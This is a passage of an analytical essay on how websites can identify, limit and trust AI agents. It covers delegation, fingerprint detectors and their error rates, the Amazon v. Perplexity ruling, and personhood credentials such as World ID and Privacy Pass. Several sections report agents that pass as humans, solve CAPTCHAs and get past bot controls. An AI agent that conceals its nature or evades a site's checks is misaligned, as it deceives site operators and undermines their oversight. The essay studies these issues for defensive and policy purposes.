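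The paper also describes a four-level scale of user identity and announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which is meant to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Rijo points out that Cloudflare has not named the members. In Cloudflare's list of 14 problems, nearly all the harm falls on websites, which are also its customers. Users and operators would probably write a different list, though the complaint about disputed purchases seems fair because nobody has settled who pays for an agent's mistakes.

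Cloudflare already offers a simpler tool for one of these problems. Suppose one of Roomfinder's customers keeps reserving rooms at the hotel with stolen cards. A Hashed User ID lets the hotel act against that one account instead of blocking Roomfinder. Cloudflare describes it as an identifier for a single domain, made by hashing the username:

ID = H(harbourhotel.example, username)

The hotel can then log, block or challenge that user, according to Cloudflare's *Account abuse protection*, without affecting Roomfinder's other customers. It doesn't need a delegation token or any help from Roomfinder. But the method works only if customers log in, and a banned customer may be able to open another account with a new email address. Each site also gets a different ID for the same person, which is better for her privacy but means that other hotels can't use the ID to find out she was banned.

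The ID also shows only which account the agent used. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, advises treating a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account. The login does not prove that a person took the action, or that the account's owner allowed an agent to take it.

### Limits on the action itself

Even a perfect chain of signatures does not show what the user intends to do. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the new identity systems will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. Cloudflare has made a similar point: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans."

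Suppose a ticket tout authorises an agent to buy 50 concert tickets. He signs the grant himself, the agent stays within it, and his bank has no objection. The grant proves that he wanted the purchase, but the venue objects to the purchase itself. Knowing his identity would help the venue ban him afterwards, but a limit of four tickets per customer would stop most of the sale beforehand, and it would apply equally if he bought the tickets himself.

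Loosemore proposes limits like this for any action with serious consequences. When an agent brings evidence, the service should check who sent it and whether the permission covers this exact action, and keep a record. With or without evidence, the service should also cap amounts, ask the person again before anything unusual or irreversible, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the action. For example, a bank could delay a first payment to a new payee until the customer confirms it on her phone. The confirmation has to reach her directly, since an agent with access to her messages could otherwise approve its own request.

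Such limits are attractive because a site can set them itself, without relying on an issuer or anyone's list, and because they also restrain agents that pretend to be people. But they subject honest customers to delays and extra questions. If the questions come too often, people will say yes without reading them.

Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed instructions and restricted means of payment can work together, but does not know whether the approach will work for benefits, health care or housing. A spending cap has no obvious equivalent when an agent files an appeal. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. People were behind those objections, not agents acting alone. The municipality could hardly have capped the number of objections, because each owner was entitled to object.

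## Agents that do not identify themselves

Grants, credentials and signatures help a site only when an agent's operator chooses to present them, and many operators don't. Their agents open pages in an ordinary browser, often on the user's own computer, so the site's server receives nearly the same request as it would if the user had clicked the link.

### What 30 agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each could carry out general tasks with little supervision, was usable without programming skills, and had either attracted wide interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The researchers used public documents, websites and demos available up to 31 December 2025, and did not test how the agents behaved. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

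| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A stable identifier and a published list of network addresses, which a site can check | 7 |
| A browser-like identifier and a home or local address | 6 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Signed requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

The figure of 21 is the least certain of these, because an agent may disclose that it is an AI even if no document mentions it. The six browser-like agents may not be meant to deceive anyone, since an agent built into a laptop's browser has that browser's identifier and that laptop's address by default. But some developers do use blending in as a selling point. For example, Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, is advertised as browsing "like a human".

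Newer evidence covers fewer agents but comes from tests rather than documents. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to their own test sites in January and February 2026. Only ChatGPT Agent identified itself with a signature. Even counting Google's later experiment, signing seems to be rare among the best-known agents.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

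Amazon went to court over an agent that did not identify itself. Comet, a browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025, runs on the user's computer much as Chrome does. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that the company's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and told Perplexity again afterwards. Amazon also objected that the Assistant did not identify itself in the User-Agent line, where identification would have let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed that line after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

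In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity answered that its Assistant is the user's tool and has no intent of its own, so it should have the same access as the user. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant works autonomously under instructions from Perplexity's servers, and that Perplexity had described it as behaving "like an efficient human shopper".

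Both companies had money at stake. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. The accusation is plausible because Amazon had launched its own agents in 2025, but a shop can also have honest reasons to want to know when software is buying.

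Amazon won the first ruling. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had indicated that the case was close, found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it considered the case.

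On 4 August a three-judge panel overturned the order. It was the first federal appeal court to apply the hacking law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, concluded for the panel that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, so Perplexity probably had not broken the law. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

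Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. Smith found the first harm too abstract and the evidence for the second limited.

The ruling decides only what "access" means for this product on the evidence then available. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. It also depends on Comet running on the user's computer. If an agent runs on its operator's machines, those machines contact the site directly, and the operator might well lose the same argument.

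In August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since amended its complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation could matter a good deal because Smith expressly declined to say how the court would rule on different facts. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store.

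Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the ruling does not stop the company from using its terms of service to decide what it allows in its store. These terms bind Amazon's customers, however, so to enforce them Amazon would have to identify which customers were using an agent and act against them. Its employees had already spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, and Amazon used that expense in court as evidence of its losses.

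### Recognising agents by their traces

A website can detect details such as a browser's version, its screen size and the way it sets up an encrypted connection, as well as how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Researchers call a pattern of such details a fingerprint. In 2026, three university teams tested whether fingerprints can distinguish agents from people.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) ran each of seven agents 1,000 times on a test site where visitors booked a flight, shopped or posted in a forum, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Fayolle and colleagues set up nine sites with different defences against bots and recorded what each visitor's network connection and browser revealed, but did not look at behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded network, browser and behavioural traces while six agents and 30 people worked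 through seven pages. Some pages had misleading buttons or delayed responses, to bring out differences in how visitors read a page.

All three teams trained statistical classifiers to label each visit. The table gives some results as F1, a score that combines the share of each kind of visit that a classifier finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect F1 is 1.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
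|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Atlas, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Skyvern | Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, OpenClaw, Skyvern | AutoGen, Browser Use, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Skyvern |
| Human visits | 56 students on their own computers | The researchers, on two Linux computers | 30 people on a researcher's laptop |
| Result with all traces | F1 of 1.00 | 99.3% accuracy | 100% accuracy |
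| Result with less information | F1 of 0.82 from browser traces alone | 59.6% accuracy from network addresses alone | F1 just over 0.6 after three requests |
| Tasks not seen in training | F1 of 0.93 to 0.97 with all traces, 0.63 to 0.80 with behaviour alone | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agents not seen in training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The top scores are impressive and are consistent with the results of the earlier pilot by Xu and Li, whose classifiers made no errors involving people. Agents evidently leave recognisable traces at present. Fayolle and colleagues even found that settings meant to hide an agent often made it easier to recognise.

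It is much less certain that a site could rely on such a classifier. The last row of the table is the most important, because real sites get visits from agents their software was not trained to recognise. Wang and colleagues say they did not design their system to identify such agents, though they think some differences between agents and people may carry over. Known agents also change, and ChatGPT Agent's browser traces varied during their experiment. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as developers release new versions, but did not test it on any.

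Another difficulty is that behaviour takes time to observe, and a site that wants to keep agents away from a page has to decide early. Wang and colleagues built a classifier from all traces that needed about a minute to reach its best performance, and one from behaviour alone that needed about three minutes. By then an agent could have read several pages or submitted a short form.

A perfect score on a few dozen people is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a classifier would wrongly flag a share *f* of all people. The chance that it makes no mistake on *n* people chosen at random is:

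(1 − *f*)ⁿ

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 9.5% has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test on 30 people. A clean result on 30 people therefore cannot confidently rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly one in ten, and a clean result on 56 people cannot rule out one in twenty. These figures assume a random sample, so tests on students at one university or volunteers sharing one laptop leave even more uncertainty. A shop would lose customers over a false-alarm rate of one in twenty, though it would be a small flaw in a laboratory.

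### How many people a site would refuse

Suppose the hotel installs a detector that catches 95% of undeclared agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, and that its website refuses everyone the detector flags. For simplicity, every visitor is either a person or an undeclared agent. The number of people refused for each agent stopped is then:

(false-alarm rate × share of people) / (detection rate × share of agents)

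If agents make 5% of visits, this gives:

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.95 × 0.05) = 0.2

The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 visits, along with two higher false-alarm rates that the small studies cannot rule out:

| People wrongly flagged | Agents are 5% of visits | Agents are 50% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 people refused, 475 agents stopped (0.2 people per agent) | 50 people refused, 4,750 agents stopped (0.01 per agent) |
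| 5% | 475 people refused, 475 agents stopped (1 per agent) | 250 people refused, 4,750 agents stopped (0.05 per agent) |
| 10% | 950 people refused, 475 agents stopped (2 per agent) | 500 people refused, 4,750 agents stopped (0.1 per agent) |

When agents are rare, the hotel, using a detector that wrongly flags 1% of people, refuses one person for every five agents it stops. When agents make half of all visits, it refuses one person for every 95 agents it stops. The detector works equally well in both cases, and the ratio improves only because there are 19 times as many agents per person.

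Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth for undeclared agents, since counting them requires detecting them. Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's figure that AI bots made up 8.7% of traffic to web pages in 2025. That figure includes crawlers that declare themselves, so undeclared agents were probably a small minority on most sites that year. But agent traffic has been growing quickly, and a shop selling scarce concert tickets may already get far more undeclared agents than a hotel does.

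More agents do not lower an individual guest's chance of refusal, which is 1% in either column. If she visited 100 sites with such detectors, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one refused her would be about 63%. In practice the mistakes would tend to fall on the same people. Someone who uses a screen reader, or who moves around a page with the keyboard instead of a mouse, might look like software to many detectors and be refused repeatedly.

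Whether refusal is worthwhile also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. It makes sense only if:

harm from admitting an agent / harm from refusing a person > people refused per agent stopped

An agent that looks at the hotel's rooms costs the hotel a fraction of a cent, while refusing a guest may cost it a booking worth hundreds of dollars, so the hotel should let both in. The Philadelphia police would do the same with their tip form, because losing a real witness is worse than reading an invented tip. A ticket seller whose stock goes to resellers in minutes has a much stronger case for refusing unidentified visitors.

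Sites often give suspicious visitors a puzzle instead of refusing them, so a person flagged by mistake loses a few seconds rather than being turned away. This works less well now that agents can solve the puzzles, and people would still have to spend time on them. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every defence, including two kinds of CAPTCHA.

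### Why an operator would sign

Operators have little reason to identify their agents unless sites treat unidentified agents worse. Suppose that half of all hotel sites welcome signed booking agents, the other half refuse them, and every site refuses any unsigned agent that it recognises. If Roomfinder signs, its agent gets into 50% of sites. If it doesn't, the agent gets in wherever a site fails to recognise it. Signing therefore pays, as far as access is concerned, only if:

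share of sites that admit signed agents > 1 − share of unsigned agents that sites recognise

When sites recognise 20% of unsigned agents, Roomfinder's agent gets into 80% of sites unsigned, so signing would be a mistake. Signing becomes the better choice once sites recognise more than half. A site can usually catch more agents by setting its detector to flag visitors on weaker evidence, but this also flags more people, so honest human visitors bear much of the burden of making identification worthwhile for agents.

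The results of one test give operators little reason to have their agents identify themselves. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's two free controls against AI bots and sent their seven agents to the site. Six finished their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which is listed as a verified bot in Cloudflare's public directory, and the researchers think it failed because it identified itself. A site owner would expect the controls to block a bot that declares itself. But identification does not always lead to a block, since ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests, got through. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

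Amazon had already said that it would not admit Perplexity's Assistant, so an honest User-Agent line or a signature could only have helped Amazon keep it out. Operators will probably identify their agents only to sites that might admit them.

Some operators also have good reasons for not identifying their agents. A shop might turn away a price-comparison agent or show it higher prices. A user might not want a site to learn that she relies on an agent because of a disability. But these reasons don't give an operator a right to use every site.

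Sites can avoid some of the conflict by rewarding agents that sign instead of punishing those that don't. The hotel could let signed agents make more requests per minute, skip puzzles or use a faster booking service built for software. None of this burdens human visitors. The card networks do something similar when they give payment tokens only to registered agents. But a reward attracts only operators that want more than an ordinary visitor gets. An operator that wants its agent to buy one suitcase at the normal price, or to send one false tip, can already do so by having the agent pass as a person.

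A site could instead restrict every visitor whose requests are unsigned, although the Web Bot Auth draft gives no grounds for doing so. This would restrict undeclared agents without the need for a detector. Unless people had another way to prove they are human, it would also restrict nearly all of them, because ordinary browsers do not sign requests either.

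## Proof of personhood and the privacy of users

If people could prove that they are people, a site could stop looking for agents and treat every visitor without such a proof as automated. Honest visitors would no longer face a detector's false alarms, and an agent would gain nothing by imitating human mouse movements. But a proof that named the visitor would end anonymous use of the web, so most designs try to prove that a person is present without revealing who it is.

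### One credential per person, from each issuer

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential with which someone can show a site that she is a real person without showing who she is. They rely on two limits of AI: software can't pass for a human being offline, and it can't break well-designed cryptography. The credential has to meet two requirements:

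- An issuer gives each person at most one. A state could offer one to every holder of a tax number, for example. The credential expires, or its holder has to confirm it from time to time, which limits theft and lending.
- Nobody can trace its use. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each site, and the sites and the issuer can't link these pseudonyms even if they pool their records.

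The limit applies per issuer because a single issuer for everyone would have too much power over people and their data. With several issuers, a person can hold a few credentials but not thousands. Friedman and Resnick's remedy for easily replaced names was stricter, since it needed one intermediary or shared records. Under the per-issuer limit, if the hotel accepts five issuers, a guest it bans can come back four times.

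Such a limit works best against someone posing as many people. Adler and colleagues cite the FCC's 2017 consultation on repealing its net neutrality rules, which drew nearly 18 million comments from bots. Allowing one comment per credential would have stopped most of them. It would not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because a single person can make a false statement.

### Checking a token without learning whose it is

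Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, already lets a site check an anonymous token. Apple's devices have used it since 2022 to skip some CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the procedure:

1. The traveller's phone picks a random number and disguises it with a second random number.
2. The issuer checks that she may have a token, for instance because she has had fewer than 100 this hour. It signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
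3. Her phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The phone later sends the original number and the signature to a site. The site checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number there before.

A toy version with small numbers shows why this works. Each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

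| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phone picks 5 and disguises it with 2 | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| Issuer signs the 7 | 7⁷ = 823,543 | 28 |
| Phone removes the disguise | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 |
| Site checks the signature | 14³ = 2,744 | 5, the original number |

The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the site saw 5 and 14. Because the phone chose the disguise at random, the issuer can't work out which customer received the token, even if the site shows it the token. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits and add further safeguards.

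Tokens like these limit how much someone can do, but they don't let a site ban anyone. A site that catches an attacker can refuse one request, but the attacker can still use the remaining tokens because nobody can revoke them. Cloudflare also points out that the issuer can't set a separate limit for each site. If someone used the same token at two sites, the sites could link her visits.

A ban needs a pseudonym that stays the same at one site. In a simple design, the phone holds a secret number that the issuer has signed without seeing it, and computes:

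pseudonym = H(secret, site's domain)

The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the site verify that the pseudonym comes from a secret signed by an accepted issuer without learning anything else. The hotel sees the same pseudonym on every visit and can block it without knowing the guest's name, while the luggage shop sees a different one. A credential is also harder to replace than the account behind one of Cloudflare's hashed user IDs.

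If a guest loses her phone and the issuer gives her a new secret, she gets new pseudonyms and her bans disappear. The issuer could instead keep enough information to restore the old secret, but then it would be storing more about her.

### World ID

The best-known attempt at proof of personhood is World ID, from World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, Torpey (2026) explains that people enrol by visiting an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs the face and irises to confirm that each applicant is a unique human. The applicant then gets a World ID, and a signed copy of the image stays on her phone. To recognise someone who has enrolled before, World must also have something derived from earlier visitors' irises to compare with the new applicant's.

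World had verified nearly 18 million people in more than 160 countries by March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. That is about one person in 450, so a site that required a World ID would exclude over 99% of the world's population. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

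Regulators and courts have also ordered World to stop or to delete data. Torpey lists the orders from Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines. *German watchdog orders Sam Altman's biometric ID project World to delete data* (Davies, 2024) covers Germany, *Data protection violation* (heise online) covers Colombia, and *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (The Record, 2025) covers Thailand. The table gives the original orders, some of which may have changed since.

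| Place | Date | Order | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning | "Unnecessary and excessive" collection of images |
| Germany | December 2024 | Delete data | Breach of EU data protection rules |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Delete biometric data | World obtained consent by offering its cryptocurrency |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Stop collecting data | The cryptocurrency was an "undue influence" on consent |
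| Colombia | October 2025 | Shut down | Payment swayed consent, and World did not explain its purposes clearly |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Stop scanning and delete 1.2 million scans | Scanning irises in exchange for payment broke the law |

Four of the six orders are based on an objection to paying users. A project that paid nobody would avoid that objection, though it would presumably grow more slowly. World now also recruits through employers, offering to put an Orb in a client's office so that staff can earn a "Human" badge for Zoom calls. An employee whose boss wants to see the badge may not feel entirely free to refuse either.

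World's product for agents is AgentKit, which it released as a beta in March 2026. The search company Exa uses it to give agents free trials, and Exa's *What is AgentKit?* sets out the procedure:

1. A person with a World ID registers her agent's address, which is tied to its signing key, in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain.
2. The agent requests a search, and Exa replies with a challenge.
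3. The agent signs the challenge.
4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the address in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number called a humanId.
5. Exa counts the request against that number. Each person gets 100 free requests a month for each of two services, shared by all her agents.

World tested the same idea by giving away 500 hats, one per verified person. Unchained reports that buyers in four countries claimed all of them and that running extra agents did not get anyone extra hats. This is a weak test because a hat gives most people little reason to cheat.

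AgentKit seems to fall short of the second requirement for a personhood credential. Exa's description suggests that every service that looks up any of a person's agents would get the same humanId. If so, two services could compare humanIds and link the person's activities. Browserbase, which rents browsers to agents, avoids this by checking AgentBook itself, so the websites its browsers visit don't see the agent's address or a World ID. But those websites have to trust Browserbase, and they can't ban the person.

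### Lending, selling and delegating

A credential proves that somebody enrolled but doesn't prove that the same person is now using it. If sites set no limits, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for money and hand them to bots. Bot operators already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, for a fraction of a cent each.

If each credential allows only one account, a buyer needs a different person to lend a credential for each account. If each lender charged $5, filing 18 million comments from separate accounts would cost $90 million. But a phisher who earns $1,050 before being blocklisted would still be willing to pay $5 for one account. Personhood credentials are therefore much more effective against schemes that need many identities than against those that need one plausible identity.

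Frequent checks make it harder to lend a proof of personhood to someone else. For a Zoom badge, World compares the image from the Orb with a live selfie and the video from the call. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if the employer prefers, and someone who took over the account in that time would presumably keep the badge.

Giving a credential to an agent is not necessarily abuse. Adler and colleagues want people to be able to vouch for their agents, so that a site can suspend a person who ignores the harm her agent does. But this undermines the plan of treating every visitor without a credential as automated, because agents may now have credentials and billions of people have never enrolled for one. A dating site that wanted no agents in its conversations would still have to detect them.

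Adler and colleagues also suggest that honest people will verify their agents voluntarily, so a missing credential will come to look suspicious. That could happen if credentials were free and nearly universal. World ID has 18 million holders, so not having one is hardly grounds for suspicion.

### What an agent reveals about its user

Signed grants and agent IDs raise a privacy problem even when they leave out the user's name. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits her medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Her instructions would reveal her condition, her budget and the interview she is hiding, while ordinary browsing would show only that she had visited some airlines' websites. Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities.

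The suitcase grant has this flaw because it contains the traveller's public key. If she uses the same key to book a clinic and a hotel near it, the three businesses can combine their records. A separate key for each would remove that link, though her bank or wallet provider would still have to vouch for every key. The grant should also include only the terms the recipient has to check. The luggage shop needs to know her spending limit but not why she is travelling. Even then, sites could track her through her network address and browser fingerprint.

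Anonymity matters most to people who could suffer for what they do online, such as dissidents or employees looking for another job. It is also easier to preserve than one might expect, because a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

The case for real names is strongest when somebody loses money. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent leaks a company's confidential files, banning its user's pseudonym won't compensate the company. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing someone requires identifying them, "which a PHC [personhood credential] alone does not achieve."

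One compromise is to reveal the customer's name only on a lawful request. Roomfinder could act as the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggest. This requires no new cryptography, but Roomfinder would see everything the customer does through its agent, and the arrangement wouldn't cover agents that people run at home.

Cryptographers have had a more private version since the 1990s. The traveller's phone encrypts her name and sends the result to the hotel:

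*c* = Encrypt(trustees' public key, name, fresh random number)

It adds a zero-knowledge proof that *c* contains the name on a credential from an accepted issuer. The hotel can store *c* but not read it, and the random number makes every *c* different, so two hotels can't match their copies. Five trustees might each hold a share of the decryption key, and any three of them together could decrypt *c*.

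Three dishonest trustees could still unmask anyone. In some countries, a lawful request to unmask someone may also be an attempt to find a dissident. The scheme also cannot meet Adler and colleagues' second requirement, that users stay untraceable even when everyone else colludes. It seems reasonable for large purchases and contracts, but a poor choice for a police tip line.

### Anonymous credentials at the IETF

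Cloudflare wants to use anonymous credentials to limit individual users of an agent company without identifying them. Roomfinder would log its customer in and let her obtain credentials from an issuer. If Roomfinder were too generous, the issuer could stop trusting it. Two new types of credential would overcome some of Privacy Pass's limits:

- An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) lets its holder make up to a set number of requests at each site, several at once if necessary. Yun (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, specifies how to issue and use it.
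- An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a hidden counter. The site lowers the counter with each request and returns a fresh credential. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, cover this type.

In the current designs, a site needs the issuer's private key to check either type. Cloudflare acknowledges that a credential it issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions that anyone could check are possible but cost more to run.

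*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), written by employees of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, proposes separating the parties that vouch for people from those that control access. Suppose a bank, a newspaper and a university each endorse their customers or students, and the hotel's filter accepts endorsements from all three. The traveller proves that one of them has endorsed her, without revealing which, and the filter gives her a credential of its own. If her agent misbehaves, the filter can reduce what that credential allows without ever learning who she is.

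The filter has to limit how many endorsements it accepts from one person:

total abuse = requests before the filter cuts off a credential × endorsements held

Someone who can send 20 bad requests on each credential and holds three endorsements can send 60.

Rescorla and Barnes apply this design to bots. Each bot stays anonymous, so a site could not block a particular bot or audit its behaviour. They accept this because anonymity also stops sites from discriminating against individual bots. They warn that if registration is cheap, an operator can collect several credentials.

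| Work | Status |
|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | Published standard, in use |
| ARC | Working-group draft, March 2026 |
| ACT | Individual draft, February 2026 |
| MoLE | Individual draft, July 2026, with an IETF mailing list but no working group |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication (Rescorla and Barnes) | Individual draft, July 2026, without significant security analysis |

Anyone can submit an individual draft, so the last three have no endorsement from the IETF.

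### Who issues the credentials

Governments are obvious issuers because they already check documents and count people. But Adler and colleagues note that about 850 million people have no official identification, and that a hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. A private issuer such as World can serve people without papers, but it also has commercial interests. Torpey reports that some of the first financial firms to try World ID for Zoom had bought World's cryptocurrency, either directly or through their crypto arms. Any issuer could also secretly create credentials for people who do not exist.

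Accepting more issuers weakens each one's power to exclude people, but it also lets a cheat get more identities. If a concert venue allows four tickets per credential and accepts one issuer, that issuer decides who can buy. If it accepts five, a ticket tout can get a credential from each and buy 20 tickets. That still stops him from buying 50, so a handful of issuers may be a tolerable compromise for tickets, though it would be a bad one for a vote.

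Whoever chooses the accepted issuers would hold much of the power, as with web certificates. Rescorla and Barnes think it would be best for bots if sites settled on a few sets of issuers, and that a large network hosting many sites might run its own. Schlesinger and colleagues concede that big filtering companies have an advantage because they see more of each visitor's behaviour. Cloudflare could therefore gain much the same influence over anonymous agents as it has over signed ones.

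Hiding which issuer vouched for a visitor would prevent the hotel's filter from treating people endorsed by a refugee charity worse than a bank's customers, as long as it accepted both issuers. But it would also make it hard to tell which issuer was endorsing spammers. Schlesinger and colleagues plan a way to measure abuse per issuer, but that part of their July draft is still a placeholder.
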